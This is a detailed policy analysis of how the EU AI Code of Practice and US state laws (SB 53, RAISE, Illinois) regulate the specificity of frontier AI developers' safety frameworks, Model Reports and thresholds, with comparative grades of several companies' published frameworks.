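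After defining its tiers, the developer must describe how it will use them to decide whether each risk, and the model's overall risk, is acceptable. It must also justify how this use ensures that the risks are acceptable. No state law requires such a justification. When a threshold is clear but reckless, a reviewer can examine the developer's justification for it.

The developer must then apply its criteria with a safety margin. The margin has to allow for the chance that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its capabilities, and that users find ways around the mitigations. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate for the risk but sets no minimum size. The details go in the Model Report.

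Under Measure 4.2, signatories will go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first take appropriate measures, which can include withholding, restricting or recalling the model, then add mitigations and repeat the assessment. This rule is firmer than anything in the state laws. But developers apply criteria they wrote themselves, so the rule is only as strict as the tiers they set and the reasons they give for them.

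### The biological weapons clause under the Code

The four versions of the imaginary developer's clause on biological weapons fare differently under the Code. They are the one-line promise of "appropriate safeguards", the procedure that ends with a committee, the testable commitment with its 20-point trigger, and the reckless variant with a 60-point trigger.

| Requirement | One-line | Procedural | Testable (20 points) | Reckless (60 points) |
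| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tier defined by capability | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measurable | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| A tier the model has not reached | No | Doubtful | Yes, until a model reaches 20 points | Yes, until a model reaches 60 points |
| Safety and security mitigations for the tier | No | Safety only | Safety only | Safety only |
| Justification | No | No | No | No, and hard to supply |
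| Safety margin | No | No | No | No |
| Forecast | No | No | No | No |

The one-line version, which probably passes in California, fails every test. The procedural version has a recognizable tier, because it depends on whether the model could "significantly help" people with limited expertise. The Code uses much the same word to describe the risk. But describing a risk is different from setting a tier for it, and the procedural clause includes no test result that would count as significant help, so nobody outside the committee could tell whether the model had reached the tier.

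Even the testable version is incomplete. The developer would have to add several things, here or elsewhere in the framework. An invented addition might read:

> We chose 20 points because the outside experts who score the plans found that smaller improvements did not fix the errors that would make a plan fail. We set a second tier at 40 points. Because the trial is small and users may find better ways to prompt the model after release, we treat a model as having reached a tier once the gap is within 8 points of that tier. The gap for our best model so far is 6 points. We expect to have a model above the first tier in 9 to 18 months, assuming scores keep rising as they have over our last four models. Once a model reaches that tier, we will strengthen its output filters and restrict access to its weights.

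A reader can check whether the 8-point margin is reasonable. With 30 people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points in their scores, the standard error of the measured gap is about 5 points. A margin of 8 points is roughly one and a half standard errors, which leaves little room for improvements after release. A critic could fairly call the margin too small, which would not be possible if the framework used the word "significantly" instead of a number.

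The final sentence of the addition is the weakest, but it complies with the Code. In the original clause, the developer promised that its filters would block at least 95% of 1,000 test requests. Measure 1.1 requires only a high-level description of mitigations, so a signatory could delete that figure and still comply. The Code therefore requires precision about the conditions that trigger mitigations but not about the mitigations themselves.

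The reckless version passes the first three tests as easily as the sensible one, but it is harder to justify. The developer would have to argue in writing that the risk is acceptable when a model raises untrained people's average score from 20% to 75%, and the AI Office would read that argument. Under the state laws, the developer could publish the same threshold without giving a reason.

### A security goal with a quantified attacker

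The Code itself specifies some of what a framework must say about the theft of model weights. Measure 6.1 requires each signatory to define a Security Goal that states which attackers its security is meant to stop. The goal must cover at least insiders and "non-state external threats", whereas a developer left to itself might write only "sophisticated attackers". In the glossary, Samwald and colleagues describe the external attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. These attackers already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

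A developer could test its security by hiring a team of about that size to try to reach the weights. Such a test would be expensive but possible to design, unlike a test against "sophisticated attackers". A developer also gains little by describing its attackers vaguely, because the minimum applies whatever it writes. Publishing a description of the attacker reveals nothing about the defenses, so the usual reason for keeping security details secret does not apply.

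The figures cover only part of the problem. The goal must also include "other expected threat actors", which the Code does not define. Whether these include foreign governments, the most dangerous attackers, therefore depends on what the developer expects, given how capable its models are.

Measure 6.2 requires mitigations that meet the goal, including those in an appendix. Some of these are exact, such as encrypting stored weights with at least 256-bit security and checking at least every six months who and what has permission to access them. Others are looser, such as "frequent" simulated attacks. A developer may substitute its own measures if they achieve the same objectives, and may phase in the protections as its models become more capable. None of the commitment applies to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

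Because Appendix 4 is so detailed, a developer that writes "We implement the security mitigations in Appendix 4" in its framework commits itself to dozens of specific practices. Writing "industry best practices" instead of "Appendix 4" would commit it to very little.

### Where the Code allows vague wording

The term "high-level description" leaves the most room for vagueness. It applies to both the general account of the developer's processes and the mitigations for each tier, and the glossary doesn't define it. On the four-level scale, it probably requires something between a mention and a described procedure.

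The chapter uses "appropriate" throughout, and the glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. This definition lets the AI Office judge a developer's mitigations objectively, by whether they work. But the word is still uninformative when a developer uses it, because a promise of "appropriate" filters does not help readers predict what the filters will block.

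Measure 3.4 lets developers express their risk estimates as a qualitative score, a matrix with entries such as "probability: unlikely", or percentages and sums in euros. Verbal scores can hide an increase in risk, since a developer can call a risk "moderate" this year and again next year after it has doubled. But nobody has the data to put a reliable probability on losing control of a model, and a figure might only make a guess look like a measurement. This freedom is easier to defend for risk estimates than it would be for tiers.

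The Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, state that the level of detail in documentation should be proportionate to the systemic risk. This sensibly spares developers of low-risk models unnecessary paperwork, but the developer makes the first estimate of the risk. A developer that underestimates the risk can therefore also justify writing less, which leaves readers with less material for spotting the mistake.

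In another recital, however, signatories accept that every measure must be read in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. A developer that gave "high-level" its least demanding meaning would have to explain how that reading served the objective. The state laws have no comparable rule for interpreting their lists.

### What changed between the drafts

The Code went through three drafts in eight months. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), published that November, already required at least one tier at which the risk would be "intolerable" without safeguards. The draft also sought comments on what the tiers should be and whether a consensus was forming. The final text still leaves each developer to define its own tiers. Between the first draft and the final text, some requirements became stricter and others looser.

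| Matter | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basis for tiers | Capabilities, harmful scenarios, expected harm and others | Similar list, but tiers must be measurable | Capabilities, with optional additions; tiers must be measurable |
| Required tier | One at which risk is unacceptable, for every identified risk | One at which risk is unacceptable, for selected risks | One that the model has not reached |
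| Common scale across developers | Where possible | Dropped | None |
| Detail on mitigations | As much as the science allows, without undermining them | "Greatest level of detail possible" | "High-level description" |
| Limits of mitigations | In the framework | In the framework | In the Model Report |
| Forecasts | Every tier not yet reached, with milestones along the way | Every capability-based tier not yet reached, in figures where possible | The next tier |
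| Risk estimates | Quantitative or qualitative | Quantitative where possible and appropriate | Any adequate format |
| Security | RAND SL3 | At least RAND SL3 | Developer's own goal, with a quantified minimum |
| Performance indicators | Many, often with 100% targets | None | None |

The largest loss is in the detail required on mitigations. Under the third draft, the 95% figure in the testable clause would have been hard to leave out, because a developer that had such a figure and omitted it could hardly claim that its description was as detailed as possible. The drafts included notes explaining many of their changes, but the final chapter has no such notes, so it doesn't explain this change.

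The final text also no longer requires a tier that the developer labels unacceptable. A developer must still explain how it decides what is acceptable, but it doesn't have to name a point at which it would stop. The second and third drafts required the framework to describe the conditions under which development would not proceed. In the final text, the general rule in Measure 4.2 largely replaces that requirement.

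The loss of a common scale matters most to anyone comparing companies, who could have used it to see, for example, that one developer's second biological tier was equivalent to a competitor's third. The drafters removed the scale because it contradicted the freedom they had given signatories to define tiers in different ways. Their reason had some merit, since a developer that measures trial scores cannot easily share a scale with one that measures the time saved by an expert. But the final text narrowed that freedom by requiring capability-based tiers, which would have made a common scale easier to build.

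The loss of the performance indicators matters less than it appears to. One measured the percentage of identified risks for which the framework defined an unacceptable tier, with a target of 100%. A developer could have met that target with one vague sentence per risk. The European Commission's third draft explains that the drafters dropped some indicators for evaluations because they were vulnerable to "specification gaming", in which a company meets the measure without achieving its purpose. Indicators that count entries in a framework have the same weakness.

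On security, the second and third drafts relied on SL3, a level on a scale from the research organization RAND. The final text instead describes a minimum attacker, ten professionals with a EUR 1 million budget. This is easier for non-specialists to understand and won't change if RAND revises its scale. But the third draft also committed signatories to achieving higher levels, such as SL4 or SL5, whereas the final text sets no exact requirement for attackers stronger than the minimum.

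The final text sets stricter requirements for tiers than the European Commission's second draft, which let a developer define a tier entirely by expected harm and did not require tiers to be measurable. Tiers must now be measurable and based on capabilities, which a developer can test before release. However, the final list of specified risks omits one that was in the second draft, large-scale illegal discrimination, leaving four.

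### A standard that depends on other developers

The Code also limits vagueness by requiring, in Commitment 1, that a framework be "state-of-the-art". A signatory can therefore fall short by writing a document much worse than what others have shown to be possible.

The glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept, at a given time, as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It defines "state of the art" as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology", which goes beyond best practice. METR concludes that signatories must meet and exceed best practice.

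This lets the standard rise without any amendment to the Code. Suppose one developer publishes a biological risk tier based on a well-designed trial, and two competitors adopt it. A signatory whose tier still depends on whether a model helps "significantly" would then find it hard to call its framework state-of-the-art, because the AI Office could point to three companies that had done better.

The same mechanism can stall if every developer keeps using "significantly", because the word is then best practice and no signatory falls behind by using it. Zhu's finding that most changes to frameworks weakened them suggests that best practice could even decline. Developers that share an interest in flexible wording could cause this decline without coordinating.

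The definition of "state of the art" offers some protection because it includes research. A published method for measuring biological assistance remains at the forefront even if no company uses it, so academics and nonprofits can help raise the standard. Their influence is limited because the developers employ many of the researchers and control access to the models. A signatory could also argue that a method from an academic paper is not yet practical.

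The Code is less clear on whether "state-of-the-art" requires detail. The second draft stated that state-of-the-art frameworks "do not necessarily have to be the most detailed, most thorough, or most conservative". The third draft kept the sentence as possible material for a recital, and the final text omits it. The omission makes it somewhat easier to argue that a vague framework is behind the state of the art, but no requirement for detail replaced the sentence.

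Measure 1.3 requires signatories to keep their frameworks at least state-of-the-art and to assess them every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the framework's adequacy, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. The assessment covers whether the framework's processes are appropriate for the company's models, looking 12 months ahead, and whether the company has followed them. It must include any failures to follow them and the reasons. The state laws require an annual review but specify none of these details.

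Every update must also come with a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, whereas California requires a justification only for material changes. If a signatory replaced its 20-point trigger with "a significant increase", it would have to record its reasons, and the new tier would probably no longer be measurable. Raising the trigger from 20 points to 30 would be much easier because the tier would still be measurable. The signatory would need a changelog entry and a new justification, and it could cite its competitors as evidence of best practice if they had already moved to 30.

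## Where the required detail has to appear

The AI Office will read a signatory's changelog, but the public may never see it. Besides the framework, developers also write a report on each model they release, which the EU Code calls a Model Report and the US state laws call a transparency report. A developer can comply with the Code by pairing a fairly thin framework with very detailed reports. The state laws come closer to the reverse, since they require a public framework but only summaries for each model.

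### What a Model Report must contain

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* require signatories to include much detail in the Model Report that they can leave out of the framework. For example, a framework needs only a high-level description of the mitigations for each tier. The Model Report must describe every safety mitigation the developer has put in place, its limitations, and how it meets the Code's requirement to withstand attempts to defeat it.

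The central item is a "detailed justification" for why the model's systemic risks are acceptable, including details of the safety margin. The developer must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which this justification would fail. The imaginary developer with the biological weapons trial might write that its justification fails if users find a reliable way around its output filters. If they do, the developer has to update the report, so it has committed in advance to treating certain events as undermining its justification.

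The report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks. It must also explain the tasks, the scoring, how the testers drew out the model's full abilities and, where applicable, how the model's scores compare with human scores. If outside evaluators tested the model, the developer must include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality allows. If none did, the developer must justify their absence.

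For each relevant evaluation, the developer must supply at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Because the samples are random, the developer can't pick the most reassuring transcripts. But if a model gives dangerous help in 5% of its answers, five samples have only about a 23% chance of including a dangerous answer, and a 90% chance would require 45 samples. The AI Office can ask for more, and the developer must then provide a "sufficiently large number".

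The framework remains useful alongside these requirements. Each Model Report must also specify how the developer intends the model to behave, including the topics on which it should refuse instructions. A brief from the research institute GovAI, *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, suggests checking this specification for omissions against other documents, including the evaluations promised in the developer's framework. A framework that promises no particular evaluation is of little use for that check.

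### What the AI Office and the European public receive

Signatories must give the AI Office their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They must confirm it at least two weeks before placing the model on the market, so the AI Office should have it about a week before release.

A signatory can submit its Model Report as late as the day of release. The report must be unredacted, except where national security laws that bind the signatory require redactions. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it immediately sends an interim version. The interim version must contain the justification but need not contain the evaluation results or the samples. The AI Office could therefore have a detailed justification for the first three weeks after a release without the evidence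 supporting it.

Signatories must also keep more detailed descriptions of their evaluations and safety mitigations for at least ten years after release, and the AI Office can request them.

The public is entitled to much less detail. Measure 10.2 requires a signatory to publish summarized versions of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the mitigations, but the Code sets no such minimum for the summary of a framework. A signatory may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine its mitigations, and the measure doesn't require it to mark or explain what it removed.

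The developer is the first to judge whether publication is necessary. There is a good argument that it usually is, because independent researchers can't help assess a risk if they don't know what the developer has tested. But a signatory that disagreed could publish nothing and still claim to comply. A European reader may learn more about a developer's thresholds from the framework it publishes for California than from anything it publishes under the Code.

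### Public frameworks and short reports in the United States

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish its framework, along with a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of that report is basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. On risk, Counsel Stack's text of the law requires the developer only to summarize its catastrophic risk assessments under the framework, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and other steps it took to fulfil the framework.

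Developers that already publish long system cards, which are technical reports on a new model, can use them to comply. But the imaginary developer could probably also comply with this:

> We assessed this model for catastrophic risk under our framework, using question sets and simulated tasks. It did not reach our thresholds. No outside evaluators took part. Our safety committee reviewed the results before release, as our framework requires.

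Another problem, besides the summary's length, is that the law asks for assessments the developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework. A developer that commits to little in its framework has little to summarize, so in the United States a vague framework tends to lead to a vague report. The EU Code avoids this because its list of requirements for the Model Report applies whatever the framework contains.

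SB 53 lets developers redact text when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe and justify each redaction in the published version, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

The redaction rule is sensible, but it applies only to text the developer wrote. Suppose the imaginary developer blacks out the "20" in its 20-point trigger. Readers can still see that there is a number, and the developer has to explain why it is withheld. That would be difficult, because knowing when a company will tighten its filters does not help anyone make a weapon. If the framework says only "significant" increase, the developer has no number to black out, justify withholding or keep on file. The rule thus gives the developer another reason to leave the number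 out.

SB 53 also does not give state officials routine access to the unredacted text, although an attorney general could presumably demand it in an investigation. The Illinois act goes further by requiring that the annual auditor receive unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, along with any other materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency receive only a redacted version of the audit report. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be machine-readable, which makes them easier to compare but not more detailed.

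Models that a company uses only internally do not need a transparency report. Instead, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Late changes to SB 53 removed these assessments from public disclosure, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers submit the summaries confidentially. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

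### How New York differs

New York requires detail in the framework, whereas the EU requires it in the report. For the transparency report, the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) still requires only summaries. New York's redaction rules are almost identical to California's.

METR's (2026) comparison of the state laws and the EU Code lists a more detailed framework as one of New York's two main departures from SB 53. The law firm Wiley's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), overlooks this difference, as Cooley's alert did. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* still included the words "in detail" in October 2026.

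New York also gives its regulator slightly more control over the summaries on internal use. In California, a developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one of its choice, but in New York a new office in the Department of Financial Services has to agree to the replacement. The office may also make rules requiring additional reports or publications.

The original RAISE Act, passed in 2025, would have given officials much better access to developers' protocols. The New York State Senate's text of that version would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a protocol with only the redactions that federal law required.

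The March 2026 amendments removed this right, along with the duty to keep repeatable test records. Governor Hochul had complained that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act gives developers a clearer list of topics. But the rule on test records was one of the most specific in the original, and officials now have less information for checking developers' claims.

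### Who sees a threshold's pass mark

An example makes the differences easier to see. The imaginary developer's threshold for biological risk is the 20-point gap in its trial, and it releases a new model that produces a gap of 9 points.

In Europe, the Code requires measurable tiers, so the pass mark belongs in the framework, at least on the stricter reading of "measurable". The AI Office sees the pass mark there and the 9-point result in the Model Report, which also explains the scoring and includes five random samples from the trial. It can compare the two numbers and question both. The public might read only that the model is below the company's biological tier, or nothing.

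In California, the public can see the pass mark if the developer puts it in the framework and does not redact it. The developer could instead write that its safety committee decides whether the model gives "significant" help, and record the 20-point pass mark in an internal memo. Neither the framework nor the transparency report would have to include the number. New York's wording would require more detail about how the committee works, but probably not the number. In both states, the transparency report could summarize the 9-point result as "below our threshold".

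| Reader | EU Code | State laws, pass mark in the framework | State laws, pass mark in an internal memo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Sees the pass mark and the full result | Sees what the public sees | Sees what the public sees |
| Public | May see neither number | Sees the pass mark unless the developer redacts it, and a summary of the result | Sees only a summary of the result |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | Not applicable | Sees the pass mark even if the developer redacts it | Sees the memo if the audit reasonably requires it |

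The EU's approach depends heavily on the AI Office having enough staff and being willing to challenge large companies, because nobody else is guaranteed to have the documents. The American approach allows thousands of people to read the framework, but the developer decides whether to include the number readers most need.

### Whether detail belongs in reports on each model

Some people would say that the framework should be thin and the reports detailed. Testing methods change quickly, so a developer that commits to specific methods in its framework must either keep running obsolete tests or keep amending the framework. A report can describe the methods the developer actually used and their results. The Code allows for changes in methods by listing material improvements in evaluation methods among the possible reasons to update a Model Report.

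Anthropic has moved in this direction. The first version of its policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the mitigations required at each. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has a long section on Risk Reports, with rules for their contents, publication, redaction and external review. The employee who led the redesign welcomes the Risk Reports in a post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, along with the removal of some old requirements that had seemed to distort the company's safety work. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the change qualified support, arguing that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow, but that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react.

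The argument is convincing about methods but much weaker about pass marks. Suppose the next model produces a gap of 26 points, and the developer publishes an excellent report explaining why help becomes dangerous only at 30. Even if every statement in the report is true and the samples are random, readers can't tell whether the developer chose 30 before it saw the result or because of it. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a clinical trial in advance to address the same doubt. Even a detailed report of the developer's findings and reasoning can't show that a worse result would have stopped the release.

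It would therefore be better to put the pass mark and its consequences in the framework, and most of the detail about testing in the report. The pass mark is hard to separate completely from the testing details, because 20 points on one marking scheme may correspond to 35 on another. A developer that changes its trial could run the old and new versions on the same existing model, then publish the converted pass mark before testing the next model. This would take much less work than rewriting the framework for every release.

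Neither system requires a developer to fix its pass mark before testing begins. A signatory's framework must be in place two weeks before release, when the developer may already know most of its test results. The developer can also change a tier after seeing a result, as long as it updates the framework, records its reasons and can still justify the tier. The AI Office could detect such a change by comparing the changelog date with the trial date, if the developer recorded the trial date. Californians could make the same comparison from public documents only if the developer had published both its pass mark and the trial date.

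## How specific the published frameworks are

By the end of 2025, few developers had published anything like a pass mark. The most detailed evidence comes from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by the research organization SaferAI. It covers only frameworks written before SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, so it can serve as a baseline for judging what the laws have changed.

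### Twelve frameworks before SB 53 took effect

The SaferAI researchers graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They scored each one on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria form four groups of equal weight: risk identification, analysis, treatment, and governance. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 10% on one it barely acknowledges, and 25% on one it partly addresses with few details. Commitments worded as "we will" score higher than those worded as "we may consider".

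Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Meta scored 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A typical framework thus falls between barely acknowledging SaferAI's criteria and partly addressing them.

A company that copied the best published practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Since companies have already published each of these practices, they can't easily argue that such commitments are impossible to publish. The commitments may still be hard to keep. Companies outside the five leading developers achieved the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and a company that is unlikely to train a dangerous model gives up little by promising to stop at a threshold.

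The composite reaches 75% for governance but 39% for risk analysis, which includes thresholds. Companies could improve their governance sections fairly quickly by copying each other, but good thresholds were harder to copy because no company had written many.

### Where the wording was loosest

SaferAI gave ten of the twelve companies at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but gave every company less than 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Readers could often learn who would make the decision, but not what result would lead the company to hold a model back.

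OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not say how likely such harm would have to be before it stopped. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining "heightened risk" or "severe harm". Eight companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, mostly because they relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". The main exception was OpenAI's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model met this threshold if it produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustained that pace for several months.

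Some thresholds also depended on competitors. Meta's applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario, so a competitor that released a similar model first could effectively raise Meta's threshold without any change to the framework's text.

Companies tended to describe the mitigations they already had and promise to develop the rest. Anthropic listed detailed safeguards for its lower level of protection but only general outcomes for the next level. Google DeepMind described measures its response "may include". No company scored above 10% for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them, so the imaginary developer's promise to block 95% of test requests would have been the best target in the industry.

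Companies were more specific about security, where they could borrow from established practice. Amazon devoted nearly three pages to it and named its encryption standards. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" but gave no details, so it scored 0%.

G42, an Emirati company, committed to annual external audits of its compliance. Anthropic committed to a third-party review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Most of the others left outside review to their own discretion, and none of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

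### A low score is not a violation

SaferAI graded the frameworks against an ideal rather than a legal standard. Many of its criteria, such as having a dedicated executive risk officer, have no counterpart among SB 53's ten topics, so a framework that scored 10% might still comply with SB 53. The researchers note that their criteria resemble parts of the EU Code, but they did not map the criteria to the Code.

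A high score also doesn't mean that a framework is safe, because the study measures whether a framework describes a practice, not whether the practice is good. The imaginary developer's reckless 60-point trigger would probably score as well as its 20-point one. Conversely, companies with strong internal practices but cautious lawyers score badly because the researchers looked only at frameworks.

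The choice of documents affects the rankings too. SaferAI put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which came third. Small differences between companies' scores therefore mean little, but this doesn't undermine the main finding, because the researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind every score.

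### Companies were already loosening their wording in 2025

Two companies revised their frameworks while SaferAI was grading them, and both lost points for it. In February 2025, xAI published a draft that committed it to external testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. In the final version, published in August, xAI dropped the commitment to external testing, wrote only that it "may notify" law enforcement, and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. By then it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

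Google DeepMind replaced version 2.0 of its framework with version 3.0 in September 2025, a week before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave the example of "2x" from "2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 refers to "historical rates" and gives no figure. It also replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

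Neither company gave clear reasons for these changes. They may have learned that the old commitments were badly designed, or they may have tightened their internal practice while simplifying the public text.

### Anthropic's two documents

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and announced that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The new document covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control over AI. It also describes how the company protects model weights and responds to incidents.

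The legal duty to follow a published framework therefore applies most clearly to the compliance framework. Anthropic can weaken its voluntary policy without changing the compliance framework, which is the document California enforces. In its announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 because the law "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later".

On February 24, 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic openly dropped one of its best-known commitments in version 3.0 of its safety policy. It had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required mitigations in place before its models reached the next capability level. According to GovAI, Anthropic did not lower any existing mitigation, but it turned some future ones, including RAND's SL4 security level, into recommendations for the whole industry.

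Anthropic argues that pausing alone may make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

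Anthropic still makes two conditional promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate AI research. It will delay as needed if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe, and Anthropic's own protections are worse. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies. An outsider would find it very hard to prove that the company had broken these promises.

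Although the revised policy is less exact about protections Anthropic will need later, it is more exact about those it already has. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic commits to keeping filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", the filters it first used against requests for help with weapons. Someone with access could check this by running the same attacks on the old and new filters. The 2025 policy had promised only that users would be "highly unlikely" to extract dangerous help consistently.

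Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how difficult exact wording can be. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible cause. A footnote explains that if the normal yearly gain in effective compute is ninefold, doubling the rate makes it 81-fold. Anthropic nevertheless revised this threshold in April and again in July, and writes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

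### OpenAI's compliance framework

OpenAI (2026) has had a similar pair of documents since May. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety policy, while a new Frontier Governance Framework serves as both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that OpenAI must give the EU's AI Office.

Some of the new content clearly comes from the legal texts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a far higher threshold for severe harm than SB 53 does, but its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risks at SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers harmful manipulation, one of the EU Code's four specified risks. SaferAI had found that only Google DeepMind covered that risk along with the other main ones.

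OpenAI's framework has a heading for manipulation but defines no risk tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand. The tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks describe only chemical and biological weapons in any detail. OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. This is a fair reason, and stating it is more useful to readers than leaving the gap unexplained. The full text for the AI Office may contain more detail.

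The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons applies when a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date is an improvement on thresholds that move with competitors' models, but OpenAI still decides what counts as "meaningful". The company says it has "pre-determined" performance levels that may indicate a model has reached a threshold, but it doesn't publish them, and it treats the final decision as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This closely resembles the imaginary developer that keeps its 20-point pass mark in an internal memo. The new document also omits the one-fifth figure for AI research, the most exact threshold in the Preparedness Framework.

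On third parties, OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". This sentence could satisfy California's wording without promising anything. OpenAI does list some ways it might use outside experts, such as testing the safeguards of models that are approaching a new tier.

The mitigation section promises "appropriate" measures without saying which apply to which tier. It has no equivalent of the safeguards clause at issue in the February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, though OpenAI does write that it will not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. The security section is more concrete. It lists encryption of model weights, approval by several people for access, and certification under ISO 27001, an international information security standard, for which anyone can ask to see a certificate.

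OpenAI writes in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (July 31, 2026) that it has strengthened its approach to safety, security, transparency and provenance in line with the EU framework. OpenAI's public framework supports this claim better on the range of risks it covers than on exactly how the company will respond to them.

### Five developers on the four levels

The grades below are judgments of wording, made on the four-level scale from omitted to testable. "Partly testable" means the developer makes at least one promise that someone with access to its records could check. Anthropic's grades are for its voluntary policy, not its compliance framework. The grades for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on passages that SaferAI quotes or describes from their 2025 frameworks.

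| Framework | Thresholds | Assessment methods | Mitigations | Third-party review | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Procedure: "fully automate entry-level AI research work" | Partly testable: "4× Effective Compute or six months" | Procedure: "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit information" | Partly testable: "approximately annual" review | Procedure: "independent validation of threat modeling" |
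| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Partly testable: "double the rate of progress" | Partly testable: "a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Partly testable: "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers" | Partly testable: "at least one external reviewer", under set conditions | Mentioned: "a number of noteworthy security controls" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Partly testable: "in 1/5th the wall-clock time" | Procedure: "high precision and high recall indications" | Procedure: "potential safeguards" | Procedure: "third-party stress testing of safeguards" | Procedure: "independent security audits" |
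| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Procedure: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Procedure: "a suite of scalable evaluations" | Procedure: "not deployed unless additional mitigation measures are implemented" | Mentioned: "may solicit and obtain input" | Partly testable: "ISO 27001 certification" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0, September 2025 | Procedure: "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Procedure: "model independent information" | Procedure: "may be updated if deemed necessary" | Mentioned: outside input is optional | Procedure: "Substantially strengthened security is therefore recommended" |
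| Meta, 2025 | Procedure: "uniquely enable execution of a threat scenario" | Procedure: "threat modelling to develop threat scenarios" | Procedure: reduce risk to "moderate levels" | Mentioned: "where relevant" | Procedure: "a small number of experts" |
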